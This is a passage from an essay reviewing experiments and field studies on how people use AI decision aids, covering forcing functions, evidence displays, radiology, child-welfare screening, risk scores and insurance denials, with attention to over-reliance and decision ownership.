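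Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgments, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people made decisions about meals for people with diabetes, with only 18 testing each design. Neither asking users for their own input nor having the AI pose questions significantly improved accuracy.

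A forcing question can also direct attention to something specific. Before accepting the tool's advice on Daniel, Susan might have to identify the assumptions behind it, for instance that someone who has taken two years off is likely to leave again. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to answer "what if" questions about changing a step, some did both, and some did neither.

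People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but did not differ significantly from those who had no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, they even had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions, so the benefit is doubtful. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful. Still, the assumption question suits ownership better than a delay does, because a countdown gives Susan time to think, but she doesn't learn from it that the tool penalises career breaks.

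### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Forcing makes Susan wait for the system's recommendation, but under Miller's approach, called evaluative AI, the system need not make one. It may still filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones. Susan would start with two options, interviewing Daniel or rejecting him. She could ask for the evidence for and against each, look into whichever she liked, and then decide.

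In two early experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that this approach improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with explained recommendations, but slightly increased under-reliance.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) used a harder task. The 375 participants each assessed four people, using 20 facts about each person to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

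| | No AI | Recommendation | Evidence | Both | Evidence on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.230 |
| Seconds per case | 41 | 41 | 56 | 57 | 52 |
| Facts people said they had used | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The group that could request evidence, as Miller proposed, had the worst average score, though the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Only 63% of this group opened the evidence on both sides in every round. The model was also at most modestly better than unaided people, so they had little to gain from its help.

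The last row of the table matters more for answerability. After people had made their decisions, Kornowicz asked them to describe how. Those without AI named about twice as many facts about the individuals as those who could request evidence. Some people may have written only that they used the AI, so a short answer doesn't prove that they had no other reasons. Still, people who could request evidence did not cite more of it, although the design was meant to engage them with it.

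A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured this using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to say yes:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases a person accepts, F is the share of false cases she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. A recruiter who invites 69% of the suitable applicants and 31% of the unsuitable ones has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of 0. If she starts inviting 84% of the suitable applicants and 50% of the unsuitable ones, her sensitivity stays the same but her threshold drops to −0.5. Her accuracy falls only from 69% to 67%, but she interviews many more unsuitable people.

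In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation had a threshold for saying that a theme was present that was 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had one that was 0.34 lower. People who explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Unaided people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. But Susan makes a value judgment when she decides how strong Daniel's case must be to earn an interview, and a recommendation might change her standard without her deciding to change it.

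Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. Over 250 applicants, that difference would add up to 82 minutes, and an application takes longer to read than 16 words.

Zeiser's point about descriptive tools also applies here, because if Daniel's career break is listed under "evidence against", the tool has already treated it as a fault. Filtering out options could influence Susan more, because she might never consider the ones removed. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a milder form of filtering, in which an AI advised against certain treatments. When it wrongly advised against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, although its advice had little effect on their decisions overall.

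### Advice split by source

A tool can also give separate advice based on different sets of information. It might assess Daniel's CV alone, then his skills test alone, then both together. If Susan saw "reject" for the CV and "interview" for the test, she would know to look for the problem in the CV.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave an overall verdict based on each car's photographs and specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Some people in each half got written explanations.

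| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Split verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw split verdicts. The gains came from people following correct advice more often. Explanations did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice, and splitting the verdict made them significantly worse at it.

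The harm came from cases in which the two sources agreed, where showing people the agreement reduced their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet the overall verdict was no more reliable in these cases than when the sources disagreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. Showing people that the sources disagreed had almost no effect.

Leaving the decision to people lowered accuracy here as well. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the best group got only 66.9% of its decisions right, while accepting every verdict would have given 75%. Susan could learn from split advice that the problem with Daniel lies in his CV, but she would still have to find out that it was the career break and decide whether it should count.

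### Access to the evidence

Susan may learn more from seeing the material the tool used. Beside its advice on Daniel, the tool could show his CV, his test answers and a reference, so that she could check whether they support the advice.

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed eight factual claims with the help of a language model. They saw its verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out, for example, where the documents conflicted, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, people chose to use the verdict or do more research.

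The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. But participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10 to 28% of people clicked them.

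The experiment suggests that explanations partly replace reading. People who got no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than those who got an explanation of the verdict (57%) or of the uncertainty (55%). If Susan reads a fluent paragraph about Daniel instead of his application, she may miss that he took the break to retrain. The experiment does not establish that access to evidence improves decisions, because everyone had access.

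Documents help most with disagreements of fact. They can also reveal considerations that the tool left out and that its explanation might not include. But people may judge evidence by superficial features. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility.

### Criteria that the user sets

In all these designs, the tool still determines what counts for or against Daniel. Zeiser's customization remedy would let Susan decide that. She would choose the criteria and their weights, the tool would rank the applicants, and she would adjust the weights if the ranking seemed wrong.

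Suppose Susan rates applicants out of 10 for experience and teamwork. Daniel gets 8 and 5, and another applicant, Priya, gets 5 and 9. If experience has weight w and teamwork has weight 1 − w, Daniel scores 5 + 3w and Priya scores 9 − 4w. Daniel scores higher only if w is above 0.57. If a tool reported this figure, Susan would not have to fix her weights in advance. She could consider whether experience deserves more than 57% of the weight for this particular team, and she could give her answer to either applicant as a reason for her decision.

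This design comes closest to the conditions for ownership, but the experimental evidence for it is thin. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which participants gave their opinions on each aspect of a decision and then discussed conflicts with the system. They relied on the system more appropriately than people who used a conventional system with explanations. However, these participants compared their judgments with the system's and did not set its weights.

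### Measuring whether the work feels like one's own

Susan might conclude that she can't tell from Daniel's application and needs to phone him. Accuracy scores often don't allow for this answer, and AI advice seems to discourage it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% without AI advice to 1% with it. When accuracy affected people's pay, the share still fell from 39% to 7%.

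Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, measured ownership directly. They gave 800 people 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation over food aid with the commander of a refugee camp. One group worked without AI, another had a chatbot, and a third received a completed analysis in a template that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with the template empty, chose which questions to pursue with the AI, and could accept or reject later changes to the analysis. Participants then rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content, and whether it reflected their own reasoning.

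The AI groups covered more of the relevant points than the group without AI, by 3.65 percentage points on average, and the template groups did better than the chatbot group. But ratings of ownership were lower with AI than without it (g = −0.42), and lower with the templates than with the chatbot (g = −0.23). Building the analysis step by step took less effort than reading a completed one, but did not make people feel significantly more ownership of it. All four groups felt about equally in control of the process, with average ratings between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7.

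So people can feel in control of how they use a system and still feel that the result is less their own. They may be right, since the AI had written much of the analysis. The results include fewer than half of the people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between groups, which makes the comparisons less certain.

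## Studies of professionals using deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments used a tool for about an hour, with no waiting list, supervisor or threat of a lawsuit. Professionals may see the same system's output thousands of times, and they are accountable for the decisions they sign. Researchers have observed them, interviewed them and examined their records, mostly in hospitals and child-protection agencies.

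### Three hospital departments without explanations

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) followed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months and recorded more than 1,000 cases. In three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the result from an AI tool, which gave no reasons. One tool circled possible nodules on lung scans, another marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the third estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The results from all three tools differed from the radiologists' opinions more often than not.

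The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements. They zoomed in on the marked area, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and compared earlier scans. For one of them, the tool marked three areas he hadn't. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and one said of the tool's output, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

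The bone-age radiologists could recheck only a single X-ray and a textbook of reference images, so looking again seldom changed their minds. They were used to working in whole years, but the tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. One radiologist said she would have no answer if anybody asked her how she knew that.

All three tools were equally opaque to their users, so opacity can't explain why only one department made use of its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. The three departments differed in all these ways at once, so the study can't separate the causes. The researchers also lacked long-term results for the patients, so they couldn't tell whose diagnoses were right.

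A lung radiologist who adds a nodule to her report after examining it can defend the decision from the scan alone, as Buijsman recommends. Lebovitz and colleagues regard the other two departments' use of AI as closer to automation, because the radiologists did not relate the tool's conclusions to their own. That description would fit someone who accepted every result unthinkingly, but the breast radiologists mostly ignored the tool. Their diagnoses were as much their own as they would have been without it, though perhaps less accurate than they could have been.

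### Agreement and disagreement in hospital records

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records, which cover many more decisions than an observer can watch. They analysed 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at an American health system between 2012 and 2024. In 2019, the health system began introducing a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the tool detects a possible clot, it shows an orange alert and a preview of the relevant image, with a heat map over the suspicious region.

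Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage doctors to accept alerts to avoid missed diagnoses and liability. The records don't show how much each explanation contributed, because a radiologist who accepts an alert after studying the scan leaves the same entry as one who accepts it for fear of being sued.

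Over five years, the median radiologist's yearly rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, while the most sceptical radiologists still rejected about half of the alerts. A radiologist who never rejects an alert resembles Susan in the case where she has not overridden her tool for three years. If the alerts are nearly always right, the radiologist may be exercising excellent judgment or may be accepting them without exercising any.

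The software also recorded when radiologists moved the cursor over the preview, which the median radiologist did for about a third of alerts. Radiologists who did this at a moderate rate agreed with 91% of alerts, while those who did it rarely and those who did it often both agreed with 81%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely used the preview bypassed the tool, while those who often used it examined its findings closely. If so, the same rate of disagreement can result from ignoring an explanation or from taking it seriously. Cursor movements are a crude measure of attention, though, because radiologists could presumably look at the preview without moving the cursor over it.

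The average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the same period, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at around 3.6 hours. Patient mortality hardly changed either. The tool may have made the work more efficient, but staffing and demand also changed, and the figures don't measure how much thought radiologists gave each diagnosis.

Radiologists can also face consequences for disagreeing with an AI. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The staff who reported on the X-rays could always see the AI's marks. The trial randomized only whether the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. Moving them up did not significantly change how soon patients had a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis.

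The AI's findings and the human report differed on at least one point in 30.3% of X-rays. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these differences and found nothing to act on in 81% of them, so the staff seem to have been right to dismiss most of what the AI marked. But some patients whose X-rays the staff reported as normal turned out to have lung cancer.

| X-ray result for patients later diagnosed with lung cancer | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
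|---|---|---|
| Human and AI both found it abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Only the human found it abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Only the AI found it abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Both found it normal | 33 | 177 |

These findings do not show that staff missed 53 cancers by overruling the AI. It looked for 29 kinds of abnormality, so it may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the person reporting definitely made a mistake. Cancers that are hard to see on an X-ray may also take longer to diagnose whether or not staff follow the AI's advice.

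Specialists do not always come to defer to a tool. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool's output with the reports that 18 chest radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had written for 650 scans with that output available to them. By a strict definition, which covered the number, size and position of nodules, the two agreed fully in only 16% of cases. A senior radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two. The reviewer could see which answer came from a colleague, so the tool may have been right more often than the review suggests, but the radiologists did not simply sign whatever it produced.

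### Call screeners in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. The tool doesn't explain the score. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

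For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 referrals to find out whether screeners followed the wrong scores. Screeners chose to investigate 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

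The screeners could have reached most of these decisions from the caller's account and the county's records alone, without noticing that anything was wrong with the tool. This makes the result more relevant to ownership, because it suggests that they had their own reasons for many decisions. Those reasons were also good by one later measure. When investigators visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in the same score range.

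De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, which often replaced real information with zeros. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped consulting the original records. Their study can't show whether either would have happened, because nobody received an explanation.

Interviews at the same office were less encouraging. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Kawakami and colleagues found screeners had very little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. The screeners made a collective game of working out what affected the score, so they were exercising their own judgment about families while guessing how the tool worked. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that following the tool's predictions would have produced racially biased decisions, and that screeners reduced the bias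 by overriding the tool.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether screeners do better with a score than without one, which neither the accident nor the interviews can establish. They randomized access to a similar tool across 4,681 referrals in another American county. Teams of about five workers met each morning, discussed the new reports and chose which families to investigate. The workers could consult a score from 1 to 20, and did so for at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

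Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. They did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score directed their attention to things it left out, such as who lived in the household and how the current allegation fitted the family's history. Grimon and Mills think the workers may also have considered whether another visit would help, apart from how much danger the child was in.

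The workers therefore used an unexplained score well, and because the trial was randomized, the improvement was probably due to having the score. They did know something important about it, that it drew on past records they could look up themselves. The trial doesn't show whether explaining each score would have helped further. The developers had used logistic regression, a readable kind of model, so hiding the reasons for a score was partly a choice about what to display.

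### Judges who depart from risk scores

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Reformers expected the scores to reduce the number of people in jail, but according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize, the scores reduced it less than expected or not at all. The main reason seems to be that judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations.

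In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention widened after courts adopted the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Each override may have had a respectable reason, and a judge may not notice the pattern, just as the banker did not notice her two credit thresholds. Requiring judges to give independent reasons, as the Wisconsin court did in *Loomis*, would not expose the pattern either, because it is visible only when somebody compares many decisions.

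A study of sentencing in Maryland examined cases in which people had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly severe. Judges may have noticed the severe mistakes more easily, or they may have preferred leniency and accepted a figure that suited them. In the second case, their own values would have influenced the sentences even when they followed the recommendation.

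### Insurance denials signed in bulk

An insurer's doctor may sign a denial of coverage without considering the patient at all, even when the algorithm involved isn't opaque. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. When the claim didn't match the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal company documents cited by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

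A doctor could understand a rule like this in a minute and might agree with it, in which case she would own the policy of applying it. But at the reported speed she couldn't have opened a patient's file, let alone noticed that the case was an exception. A better explanation of the software wouldn't have helped, because she had no time to read it.

The dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, involves both opacity and incentives. The tool estimates how long an elderly patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care against the advice of the patients' doctors and pressed employees to keep stays close to the predicted length. They also allege that patients who appealed won about nine times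 in ten. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to planning care.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law pre-empted them, but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. If the families can prove that employees had such targets, even an employee who fully understood a prediction and thought it wrong would have had a strong reason to follow it.

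Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, though insurers may use AI in their reviews. Requiring a doctor's signature would have changed little at Cigna, where doctors were already signing denials. The law's requirement that the professional consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances is more useful, but regulators would need records of how long reviewers spend on each file to enforce it.

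### What professionals say they need

When asked what would help them stand behind a decision, many professionals want ways to check the system's output. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI for chest X-rays daily for four years, and with 10 AI experts. The radiologists wanted a heat map, a confidence level for each finding, and information about what the tool was good and bad at. Some also wanted an explanation of why it had flagged something, but as a group they had little interest in the algorithm itself.

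Several said they read the X-ray, formed an opinion, looked at the AI's output and then went back to the X-ray to examine any difference. Over the years they had learned which mistakes to expect from the AI, such as taking a nipple shadow for a nodule, and they wanted an easy way to report them. Knowing how a tool tends to err is much like the second-order knowledge that Karlan recommends to Hallie, and it takes far longer to acquire than a laboratory session allows.

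Local evidence matters to other doctors too. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists were most confident, at 9.3 out of 10, in AI that had been tested on local data. Emergency staff in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* relied heavily on a tool for detecting fractures but thought it crucial that its diagnosis fit their own examination of the patient. Cardiologists surveyed in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more tests if an AI contradicted them. Others said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's records more widely. A doctor with three minutes per patient may not carry out these intentions.

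Two reviews give reasons to doubt that the features professionals ask for will be enough. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a system, even when its recommendations are wrong. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than beginners, though the studies disagreed about this. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) examined 35 studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Explanations often failed to reduce this bias, and overly technical or overly simple ones could make it worse. Making more effort to verify the advice did reduce it.

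Romeo and Conti included only quantitative experiments, so their review can't establish how often people at work have the time or the authority to make that effort. Interviews can at least identify obstacles that experimenters might not think to include. One Thai radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are "afraid to argue with it". A clearer explanation might give such a doctor grounds to object, but she would also need to know that her hospital would support her if she was wrong.

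### Learning the job with the tool

The screeners in Allegheny County had learned to assess families before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job afterwards will be as ready to disagree with the tool. Another of the Thai radiologists thought that new graduates were more likely to accept AI outputs without question. The Swedish hospital staff studied in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* were more hopeful, and believed that their tool improved junior radiologists' skills by pointing out subtle patterns they might have missed.

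Even experienced professionals may lose some of their skill by relying on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of doctors who had used AI extensively to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22%, down from 28% before they started using AI. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall. But if relying on AI caused it, these doctors had also become less able to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations are of little use to people who can no longer judge their quality.
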